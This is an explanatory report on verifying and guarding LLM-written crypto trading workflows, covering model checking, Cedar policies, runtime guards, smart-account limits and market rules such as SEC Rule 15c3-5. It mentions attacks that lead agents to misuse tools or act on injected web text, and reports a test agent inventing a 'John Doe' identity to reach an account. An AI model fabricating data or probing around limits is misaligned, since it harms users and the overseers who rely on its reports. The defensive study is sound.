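A model checker searches the possible states of a system for a path that breaks a rule. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used one to judge plans written in English. A language model translated each plan into a system of states and transitions, and its goal into a formula of linear temporal logic, which can express that something happens eventually or always. NuSMV, a standard model checker, then checked the system against the formula.

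One technique that NuSMV offers, bounded model checking, turns the search for a violation within k steps into a problem for a solver:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ the property fails

Here ∧ means "and". A solution is a path that begins in an allowed initial state, takes only allowed steps and breaks the property. In the trading example, each step would be a sale that the 3% gate admits, and the property would be that the total loss, measured at the starting price, is at most 5%. A search one step deep finds no violation, but a search two steps deep can return two sales of 25 ETH, which together lose 5.04%. The bound k matters because a clean result for one sale doesn't rule out a violation after two. If a workflow has a fixed maximum number of trades, that maximum is a natural value for k.

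Ramani and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model whether the plan was valid. "Undecided" means the software could not parse the translation.

| Model | Method | Undecided | Correct, among decided plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | translation and model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgment | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | translation and model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
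| GPT-5 | direct judgment | 0% | 99.6% |

Model checking was less accurate than direct judgment for both models. GPT-5 with model checking was right about 89% of the time if undecided plans count as failures. In some cases, its translation of a plan passed the check but did not fully reflect the original. Model checking does provide a counterexample that a person can inspect, but any guarantee applies only to the translation.

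Generated trading workflows have an advantage here because they are already graphs with typed fields. Ordinary software can translate such a graph into solver conditions the same way every time, without a language model. The remaining step is to state the limit that the workflow must stay within.

### Proving the code that checks each action

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, had a language model write that limit and the code that enforces it. The model reads a safety request in English and writes a Python function that allows or refuses an action. It also writes preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterward. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available, and tests the function. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the standard statement

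{precondition} function {postcondition}.

The proof shows that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition is true when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks the agent's actions as they happen.

For a price-impact gate, the precondition might be that the amount and the reserves are positive, and the postcondition that every allowed order has an impact of at most 5%. If the model writes 50% instead in both the function and the postcondition, Nagini will still prove that the function satisfies the postcondition. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model can get the conditions wrong and that the user has to check them.

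They tested VeriGuard on attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| a language model judges each action | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 63.3% |

Both defenses stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. Much of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard intervenes. In its best setup, VeriGuard halted the suspicious tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. When it only blocked the action, agents completed 38.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the language-model judge.

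It is also unclear how much the proof contributes. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one by one, the attack rate apparently reached zero before they added formal verification. The table is therefore evidence for the whole system but provides little evidence about the proof. This doesn't count against proofs, because a benchmark with a limited set of attacks can't measure protection against the attacks it leaves out.

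Another weak point is that a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments when the function runs. If it reads an order for 1,000 ETH as 100, the proved function gives the correct answer for 100 ETH instead of the actual order. A trading system can avoid this by taking the amount directly from the field that the swap will use.

Another system, *Agent-C*, runs the solver while the model is still writing its tool call and uses it to steer the model toward a call that obeys the rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its rate of useful results from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey also rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, because each claim is based on one or two studies in narrow settings.

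### Comparing permissions

A similar question for access-control policies is whether a new set of rules permits anything the old set refused. Cedar is a language for writing such policies. A request specifies who wants to take which action on which resource, and in what context. Cedar allows the request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

*Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. To compare two sets of rules, the solver looks for a request that one allows and the other refuses. In the paper's example, a rewritten policy allowed fewer requests than the original, and adding a condition fixed it. The designers kept the language simple enough that the solver can in principle always determine whether two sets of rules differ, without false alarms or missed differences.

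*AutoCedar* (2026) applies this to policies that a language model writes. Many requirements can be written as Cedar policies, so the solver can check that the model's policy permits only what an approved policy also permits. *AutoCedar* computes the target from documents that people have reviewed and fixes it before the model starts, so the model can't loosen the standard it has to meet.

This comparison works well for trade limits. An approved policy might permit swaps with a price-impact limit of at most 300 basis points. Suppose a model writes a policy that also permits any swap marked "urgent". The solver would return an urgent swap with a limit of 5,000 basis points, revealing the loose limit before anyone places an order. However, the comparison covers only the fields in the request. Cedar cannot access the pool, so other software has to measure the price impact and supply it.

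An error could disable a trading limit written in Cedar. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a rule that causes an error drops out of the decision. Suppose one rule permits all swaps and another forbids those with an impact above 3%. If the impact field is missing and the second rule causes an error, the first still permits the swap. It is safer to write the limit as a condition in the permit rule, because a permit rule that causes an error permits nothing. Cedar's validator can also catch some of these mistakes in advance.

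### What if the specification is wrong?

A proof is useless to the user if it proves the wrong limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the field's bottleneck and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a planning language were semantically correct.

The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Models had to translate descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL, a language for giving planning software a starting state and a goal. The tasks were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and its reference solution into graphs, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched.

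GPT-4o's translations were readable in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the benchmark's own examples. The 24.8% and 34.2% are the scores of two models from 2024, not a general range.

Many of the mistakes were also rather technical. The models often added types to objects when the task's definition had none. That counts as an error on the benchmark, but this kind of mistake doesn't turn a 5% limit into 50%.

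Later work makes the old figures look even less representative. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that half of the benchmark's 6,172 floor-tile problems are faulty. The English text omits the robot's position and describes the grid in mirror image, so a faithful translation gets no credit. These problems make up about a fifth of the test set, too few to explain GPT-4o's low score. But in a sample of 300 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 239 of the 242 that had a correct answer.

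*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93% to 98% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, after up to two rounds of repair. The perfect score is puzzling because the set included floor-tile problems, half of which should have been impossible. The sample may have come mostly from the intact half.

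Current models can thus translate these toy problems almost perfectly, but problems with numbers seem to be harder. On 60 problems involving time or quantities, Rosa and colleagues found that planning software and a language-model critic accepted at least 93% of the two models' final translations, yet only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The comparison is strict, and a translation can differ from the reference without being wrong. Still, some errors were missing starting values and missing or incorrect quantities to optimize, which are worryingly similar to a missing trading limit.

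Vaccarino and colleagues also tested numerical constraint problems. On its first attempt, Sonnet 4.6 got 40.4% right on one benchmark and 61.6% on another. Many failures on these problems at least caused an error when the software ran. Omitted constraints are more dangerous because the specification still runs normally. Vaccarino and colleagues say these omissions are the main type of fault missed by their own repair tool, which uses fixed rules to find faults.

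Review by a language model is of limited help. In the same study, models that reviewed and rewrote their own specifications broke 11.8% of the correct ones, while the rule-based tool broke 1.3%. Rosa and colleagues found that a critic based on the small model GPT-4.1 mini agreed with human judgment in only 13 of 24 cases.

### Can people write the limits by hand?

One reply is that trading limits don't need translating, because a person can write them once, in fixed units, and use them for every workflow. A service needs perhaps half a dozen limits: price impact, slippage, the value of one trade, the total value, the total loss and the time allowed. The translation benchmarks require far more than this, because each problem has its own objects, starting facts and goal.

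For a service's outer limits, this reply is convincing. The model never touches them, so its translation errors can't weaken them.

Limits written by hand can still be bad. The outdated gas ceiling in the Aave trade was a single hardcoded number. People can also choose the wrong thing to measure. A loss budget that takes each price from the current pool would have counted only about a quarter of the loss in the four-lot example, even though it looks sensible. Because there are so few limits, an expert can review each definition carefully and use a solver to look for cases like this one.

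A user's own instructions are harder to handle this way. Someone might ask to sell only while ETH stays above 3,200 USDC and to keep enough to repay a loan. A fixed list can't cover every such request, so a model still has to interpret them.

The two can work together if the service's outer limits act as policy caps on whatever the model translates. If the model then mistakenly turns a user's 1% into 10%, the user may lose more than they wanted, but no more than the service's proved maximum.

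## What can a runtime guard stop, and what does it cost?

A loss budget works only if a runtime guard checks every sale while the workflow runs. The guard is software outside the model that allows, changes or blocks each action just before it takes effect.

Checks made before the run can go out of date. Suppose a tester tries a workflow that sells 40 ETH into the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC. The sale loses 4.1%, which is within the tester's 5% limit, so the workflow passes. Depositors then withdraw 90% of both tokens. The pool's price is still 3,000 USDC per ETH, but the same sale now loses 28.7%. A fresh quote would include that loss, so the slippage tolerance wouldn't stop the sale.

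Some values don't exist until the workflow runs. A workflow might sell ETH for USDC and then buy AAVE with whatever it received, so the size of the second trade depends on the first. A tester can try a range of sizes in advance, but only a check during the run can use the actual size.

A gate inside the workflow also runs when the trade is made, but the model wrote it and set its threshold. The model should not be able to set or change a guard's limits.

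### What a guard needs

A guard for trades has five requirements:

1. Every action passes through it. If the trading software can also reach the exchange directly, a workflow can trade with no check at all.
2. The model cannot edit its limits. A field like Cosmos's "allow_unsafe", which the model can set in its own request, breaks this requirement.
3. It reads fresh data. Suppose the guard still uses a price of 3,000 USDC after ETH has risen to 3,300 elsewhere. A payout of 2,850 USDC per ETH then looks like a 5% loss, but the real loss is 13.6%.
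4. It refuses when data are missing. Without the reserves or a price, the guard can't calculate the loss, and skipping the check is the same as having no limit.
5. The trade that executes is exactly the trade it approved. Otherwise, another component could raise the amount from 10 ETH to 100 after the check.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) discusses FORGE, a system that enforces authorization rules on AI agents. FORGE's guarantee depends on checking every action and on accurate observations. The paper also notes that even a correctly enforced policy can allow violations. A guard that meets all five requirements but has a 50% limit would let the 100 ETH sale through.

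### The 100 ETH order meets a guard

Suppose the guard limits the quoted loss to 5% of the order's value at an independent price, and the slippage tolerance to 1%. The workflow has its own gate, which the model set at 50%. With the pool back at its original size, the order goes through these steps:

1. The workflow asks to sell 100 ETH for at least 269,263 USDC. The guard copies the order and works only with that copy from then on.
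2. The guard reads the pool's current reserves and gets a price of 3,000 USDC per ETH from another source.
3. It calculates a payout of 271,983 USDC for ETH worth 300,000 USDC, a loss of 9.3%.
4. It refuses the order and reports that the largest sale it would currently allow is just under 50 ETH.

The guard could reduce the order to 49 ETH automatically, but it is better to let the user decide, because they asked to sell 100 ETH and may prefer to wait or use another pool.

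Say the user agrees to sell 45 ETH for now. The quote is 128,816 USDC, a loss of 4.6%, so the guard approves the order with a minimum payout of 127,528 USDC. If another trader sells 10 ETH first, the pool can pay only 126,335 USDC and the exchange cancels the sale. The exchange has to enforce the minimum because the guard can't recall an order after sending it.

If the first sale succeeds and the workflow immediately tries to sell another 45 ETH, the second sale would return 118,194 USDC. That is 4.4% below the pool's new, lower price but 12.4% below the independent price, so the guard blocks the sale. A cumulative loss budget, as in the previous section, would also limit the total loss from sales that are each small enough to pass this check.

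### Which policies can a guard enforce by stopping a run?

The computer scientist Fred Schneider answered this question in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which Kumar and colleagues cite as part of the formal foundation for runtime enforcement. The monitor in Schneider's analysis watches a single run, can't see the future and can only stop the run. It can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, which means:

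if a run breaks the policy, some finite beginning of that run has already broken it, and no continuation can repair it.

The loss budget from the previous section has this form. It adds up losses and never subtracts gains, so once the total exceeds 9,000 USDC, later trades can't bring it back down. The policy "The run must end with a loss below 9,000 USDC" doesn't have this form. A run that is down 20,000 USDC could still recover, so a monitor can't determine at that point whether the run will violate the policy. This is a good reason to define a budget so that gains don't offset losses.

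"The workflow must eventually confirm the trade" isn't a safety property either, because the confirmation might still come however long the workflow has waited. Stopping the run can't produce the confirmation. Adding a ten-minute deadline lets the guard detect the failure, but the guard still can't make the blockchain respond.

Other policies can be tested only by comparing several runs. For example, checking that two wordings of a request get the same protection takes more than one run, so it still requires metamorphic testing.

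Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the guard must also be able to observe the relevant event and prevent it. For example, it can detect that another trader's order moved the price, but it can't block that order.

A guard that can change actions, for example by adding a missing minimum payout, can do more than one that only stops them. Kumar and colleagues mention shield synthesis, a related technique for building monitors that correct unsafe outputs, and acknowledge that Koan-Safe offers no comparable guarantee.

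Blocking a trade can also lose the user money. Suppose a workflow has to sell ETH for USDC to repay a loan before the lender seizes the user's collateral. If the guard blocks the sale because its price impact is 6%, the user may lose more than 6%. A service could allow a higher limit for repayments, but it has to set that limit in advance and verify that the money goes to the loan.

### AgentSpec's rules

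Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing guards as rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more conditions) and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions are true). This is their example for an agent with access to a bank account:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
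end
```

Just before a transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the agent pauses and asks the user.

A rule can ask the user, stop the run, carry out a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider. In a trading guard, asking the user is a soft block and stopping the run is a hard block. Telling the model to reconsider is a poor way to enforce a maximum loss, because it leaves the decision to the model that made the mistake.

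A price-impact rule in the same format might look like this:

```
rule @limit_impact
trigger Swap
check !impact_confirmed_below(5)
enforce stop
end
```

The double negative blocks the trade when data is missing. The simpler condition "impact_above(5)" could fail to trigger without the reserve data, much like the Cedar rule that is skipped when the impact field is missing.

AgentSpec attaches to LangChain, a common framework for building agents. It can intervene before an action, after the agent observes the result, and when the agent finishes. If the finished workflow runs outside LangChain, the guard has to be part of the software that runs it.

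Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, none of which traded. In the first test, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run Python code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which fits their table if they excluded two categories in which the agent's code never contained the intended fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%.

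Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, which would make about one flag in six a false alarm.

The second agent controlled a robotic arm. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. Once the rules were active, it completed none of them, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent, a self-driving system, obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios with the rules active.

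These results are good, but they only show how well rules handle known dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the coding and robot rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. A costly trade is a known danger, and it is easier to define in a rule than "risky code".

The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules. Its rules for the robotic arm had a precision of 95.56% but a recall of only 70.96%, so they missed nearly three in ten dangerous cases. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight test scenarios. Newer models would probably do better.

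According to Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec adds only milliseconds to each action. Ethereum adds a new block about every 12 seconds, so this delay is negligible for the trades discussed here.

### Spending limits in the account

On a blockchain, the account can act as a guard, but an ordinary Ethereum account lets anyone who holds its private key sign any transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares this with ordinary web services, where an access key can have a narrow scope and mistakes usually cost less.

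A smart account is a program on the blockchain that holds tokens and accepts or rejects transaction requests. The Ethereum standard ERC-4337 supports such accounts, so permission to make a transaction doesn't have to depend on having a single master key. The owner could give an agent a key that works only until Friday, only with one exchange and for at most 10 ETH a day. The account would enforce these limits even if the model ignored all its instructions.

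Enforcing limits in the account that holds the tokens is a strong way to make sure every action passes a check, because the tokens can't leave without the account's approval. The owner must not give the agent permission to change the limits. Ethereum's *ERC-8196* proposes a common interface for wallets that enforce a policy on AI agents.

A spending limit doesn't restrict the price of a trade. Selling 10 ETH into the tiny SushiSwap pool from the Aave trade would lose about 36%. The limit protects the user's other ETH but allows this sale. To prevent it, the account must also require a minimum payout based on a price that the pool can't influence.

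### Approvals for one exact transaction

A signature may show only that an authorized program sent a request. IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft internet specification, describes how someone could exploit this by getting an authorized program to change either the recipient or the amount of a payment. To prevent this, the draft ties each approval to the payer, account, amount, currency, recipient, purpose, policy version and place of settlement.

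Algithami proposes a similar approval for blockchain agents, called a Policy Decision Record. This signed decision covers one intent, names who may execute it and expires after a set time. A hash, a short fingerprint of the data, links the decision to the intent and no longer matches if anyone changes the intent.

Policy-Attested Contract Execution, or PACE, a system by Karanjai and colleagues (2026), extends this to the transaction itself. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a signed policy decision binds the approved intent and a simulation report to the exact bytes of the transaction, and a smart account enforces the decision. Applied to the 45 ETH order, an approval of this kind would work roughly as follows:

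1. The user approves an intent to sell 45 ETH for USDC within the service's limits.
2. The software builds the transaction, including the minimum payout of 127,528 USDC, and simulates it on a copy of the market.
3. The guard checks the result and signs a decision containing fingerprints of the intent, the simulation report and the transaction.
4. The smart account compares the submitted transaction with the approved fingerprint and rejects it if a single byte has changed.

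The approval should also work only once. Otherwise, someone could submit the same 45 ETH sale repeatedly, and every copy would match.

The simulation can still be out of date by the time the transaction reaches the exchange. The minimum payout protects against this because it is part of the approved transaction. But if the policy is loose, a bad trade can pass it, and the signature then only ensures that the trade goes through unchanged.

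### The other PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated system, Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement, for tool-using agents in general, including ones that send email or edit files. It is meant to stop malicious text in a web page or tool description from causing an action the user never requested.

Just before each tool call, PACE freezes the call's arguments and refuses the call if it can't pin the data involved to a specific version. It then traces where the arguments came from and checks the call's effects against the user's request. Permission comes only from that request, so the model can't grant itself more. The permission can also limit resources, arguments, budget and time.

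Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. They compared it with other defenses in 79 combinations of test and model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents' normal performance fell by at most three percentage points.

The tested version doesn't have the paper's full formal guarantee because it can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked, and it can repair a call without certifying it again. Li and colleagues prove properties of a stricter version but ran no experiments on it. They also tried attacks that adapt to the defense, and none of 30 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the earlier formula for zero failures.

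This kind of guard could stop a web page from redirecting the user's ETH to someone else. It wouldn't necessarily stop the sale of 100 ETH at a 9.3% loss, because the user asked to sell 100 ETH. To stop that sale, the guard would also need a limit on losses, set in the user's request or the service's policy.

### Agent accounts at brokers

Brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents access stock and other trading accounts. Robinhood, a US broker, launched AI agent accounts in July 2026, and at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users showed interest within a month (Adoni, 2026, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*). A spokesperson told Adoni that customers can limit the money and assets available to the agent, watch what it does and quickly disconnect it.

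Customers can also choose to approve every credit card purchase by hand. The promise for trades is weaker. The spokesperson said agents will preview orders "when appropriate", but didn't explain when that is or whether the order always waits for the customer's answer.

The limit on capital works much like a smart account's spending limit. If a customer gives an agent $1,000 and the account can't borrow, the agent can lose at most $1,000. But the customer could lose most of that through bad prices or constant trading without exceeding the limit. The safeguards the spokesperson listed don't include a maximum loss per trade. Robinhood may well have other checks on customers' orders, and the law requires some, as the next section explains.

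Robinhood also says customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and what the agents do, so the choice of limits is very important for anyone who connects a model to an account.

Manual approval is practical for someone who trades twice a week, but not at higher speeds. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called manual approval unrealistic for agentic trading and said the bank was considering measures including kill switches and circuit breakers. A kill switch can prevent further bad orders only after a person or a system notices the first one.

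### The tau-bench study

A guard's record, like the safe-rate in DeFiFlowBench, means little without a count of the work that still gets done. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study in which guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes. The study's original results don't support reading these figures as evidence that the guards made the agents almost useless.

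In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran their study on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up or change bookings and orders. It completes a task if the database ends up in the correct state.

The study covered 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each task three times in each of three setups, for a total of 2,970 runs:

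- In the baseline, the model's actions took effect immediately.
- In the second setup, called Triad, the same model also wrote a plan and reviewed each proposed action before it ran.
- In Triad-Safety, the reviewer also received explicit safety rules.

If the reviewer rejected an action, the agent could try again. A completed task counted as safe only if the agent verified the customer's identity, got confirmation for irreversible changes and invented no data. The table compares the baseline with Triad-Safety.

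| Model and tasks | Completed, baseline | Completed, Triad-Safety | Completed safely, baseline | Completed safely, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents safely completed almost no tasks even without a guard, so the guard can't have caused the low rates of safe completion. Triad-Safety slightly raised the share of safely completed tasks in three of the four settings and barely changed the total number completed. Its clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the two guarded setups processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the baseline.

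The 94% figure covers only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks, and is the share of its rule-breaking proposals that the reviewer caught. Yet an audit found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, and nearly all the tasks it completed were still unsafe.

The reviewer was instructed to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, which probably explains much of this, since invented identities were a common violation. In one baseline run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The test system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A reviewer following its instructions would have approved that search.

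Sah and colleagues emphasize that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but agents rarely succeeded without one either. In the guarded setups, runs with a rejection and no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Runs with both succeeded 7.7% of the time, though difficult tasks may have caused the errors as well as the failures.

### How much of this applies to trading?

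The exact percentages are of little use to a trader. The models had 9 and 20 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's leading models. According to the survey, no one has replicated the study. In addition, the reviewer was a language model interpreting rules, whereas a price-impact guard can use arithmetic.

Refusing a trade is often correct, whereas an agent that gives up on a customer-service task has usually failed. Neither this study nor the tests of AgentSpec and Li and colleagues' PACE measured how many sensible trades a price limit would block. Blocking such trades is likely to be a trading guard's main drawback.

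A fixed workflow usually stops after a refusal, while an agent that can replan may try smaller orders or another pool. Replanning can help, as it did with VeriGuard, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a costly route that the limits don't block. Every new attempt therefore has to count toward the same budget.

A model can make up a token address or an amount as easily as a customer's name. Sah and colleagues suggest having a program check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result. A trading guard could check token and pool addresses this way and take the amount from the user's confirmed order.

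After three rejections in a row, the software in the experiment accepted the agent's last proposal so that the run could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, and Sah and colleagues counted any resulting violations. In a trading system with real money, the guard has to keep rejecting dangerous trades, or a workflow could get a ruinous one through by resubmitting it.

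## What do market rules already require of automated order systems?

A broker that gives customers access to a US stock exchange must by law run something close to the runtime guard described in the previous section. European trading firms have similar duties. These rules are older than AI-generated workflows, but most of them apply to an order regardless of who or what wrote the software that sent it. Regulators have already brought enforcement cases in which a limit was missing, far too high or easy to dismiss.

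### The US rule on market access

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no checks in between, a practice called naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

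Each of those orders is worth only $6,000, so a cap on the size of a single order would let them all through. A $5 million limit on the customer's total would catch the fault in less than a second, when the 834th order exceeded it.

The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), has five main requirements:

1. The broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
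2. It must reject orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is outside set limits, either singly or over a short period, or because they look like duplicates.
3. It must block orders that break trading rules, and allow only approved people and accounts to use the system.
4. It must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with a narrow exception for other registered brokers.
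5. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker's checks must stop a bad order before it goes to the exchange. The broker can't send the order and then rush to cancel it, or scramble it so that the exchange can't process it. If a broker uses separate control systems at several exchanges, it has to coordinate them, for example by dividing a $5 million limit into smaller limits that add up to $5 million. This prevents two copies of a workflow from each spending a full loss budget, the problem described earlier.

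The financial checks are meant to limit the broker's exposure, so they protect the customer less than they seem to. A customer with $5 million in cash could sell thinly traded shares at a terrible price without exceeding a $5 million credit threshold. The price check protects against such a sale.

### What RTS 6 adds

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, is more detailed, especially about what a firm must do before an algorithm trades. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

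Before using a trading algorithm, a firm has to test that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works in a stressed market. The tests must run in an environment separate from the live trading system. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize the launch and any substantial update. The firm also has to set limits in advance on how many instruments and venues the algorithm can trade, on its positions, and on the price, value and number of its orders. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

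Once the algorithm is live, RTS 6 requires several automatic limits. The right-hand column gives the closest equivalent in a trading workflow.

| RTS 6 control | What it does | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | blocks or cancels orders outside set price limits, singly and over a period | price-impact gate that uses an independent price |
| Maximum order value | blocks orders worth an unusually large amount | notional limit |
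| Maximum order volume | blocks orders for an unusually large number of units | cap on tokens per trade |
| Message limit | stops excessive submissions, changes and cancellations | limit on attempts |
| Execution throttle | disables the system after a set number of repeats | limit on trips around a loop |
| Kill function | cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once | emergency stop |

After the throttle disables the system, only a designated member of staff can turn it back on. The kill function can't undo completed trades, so in a workflow that swaps tokens in a pool, there may be nothing left to cancel by the time someone uses it.

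RTS 6 allows firms to override a block on an order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorize it. This is much stricter than a warning the trader can dismiss, and it resembles the single-trade exception proposed earlier for generated workflows.

Each year, the firm must also assess its systems and produce a validation report. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management must approve it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the controls keep working under load, but they don't show whether a limit is sensible, so a collar set at 50% could pass at any volume.

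Under the EU definition, trading counts as algorithmic only if a computer automatically determines some aspect of the order other than which venue receives it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). A workflow that passes a user's fixed order to an exchange might therefore fall outside the definition, while a router that also decides how to split the order falls within it. The US rule does not depend on this distinction because its checks cover all orders, including those a person types in.

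### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money and reports that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Testing was less consistent, and some firms ran simulations that were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Some had also not documented who was responsible for which control. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

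The review's comments on purchased software are the most relevant to generated workflows. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm. A firm that runs a workflow written by a language model is in much the same position, except that it may have no vendor tests. RTS 6 holds the firm fully responsible in either case.

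The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026, drawing on national regulators' 2024 review of pre-trade controls. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but according to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their trading algorithms in the annual self-assessment. The briefing isn't binding, but it indicates what supervisors will probably ask about.

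Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the briefing's approach to pre-trade controls as a shift "from presence to precision". On this reading, a firm has to show that its controls are well calibrated, and it needs cumulative checks so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting an order. The calibration expectation is relevant to the 50% gate, and the expectation of cumulative checks is relevant to the ten sales of 10 ETH that each passed a 5% gate.

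### Knight Capital: no check after the router

Knight Capital was a large US trading firm that handled stock orders for other brokers' customers. Its router received each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the market until it had filled the parent. The SEC's October 2013 order describes how this router caused one of the best-known software failures in finance.

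In July 2012, Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. When flagged orders arrived on the morning of August 1, 2012, the eighth server kept sending child orders without detecting that it had already filled the parent orders.

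Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and unwanted short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

The missing control was a check between the router and the market. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it and enforced a simple condition for each parent order:

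shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

Power Peg would have broken this condition within moments. A total capital threshold could also have stopped it, but later. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no automatic block enforced it, so in practice the limit relied on people checking it.

An ordinary test of the new code in a separate environment would probably have passed, because the fault came from the installation, not the new code. To catch it, Knight needed to compare the software on all eight servers or send a flagged test order through each one. A structural check of the old code could also have found the fault. With the share count marked as the gate, the deletion check described earlier would have shown a route from the incoming order to the market that bypassed the count.

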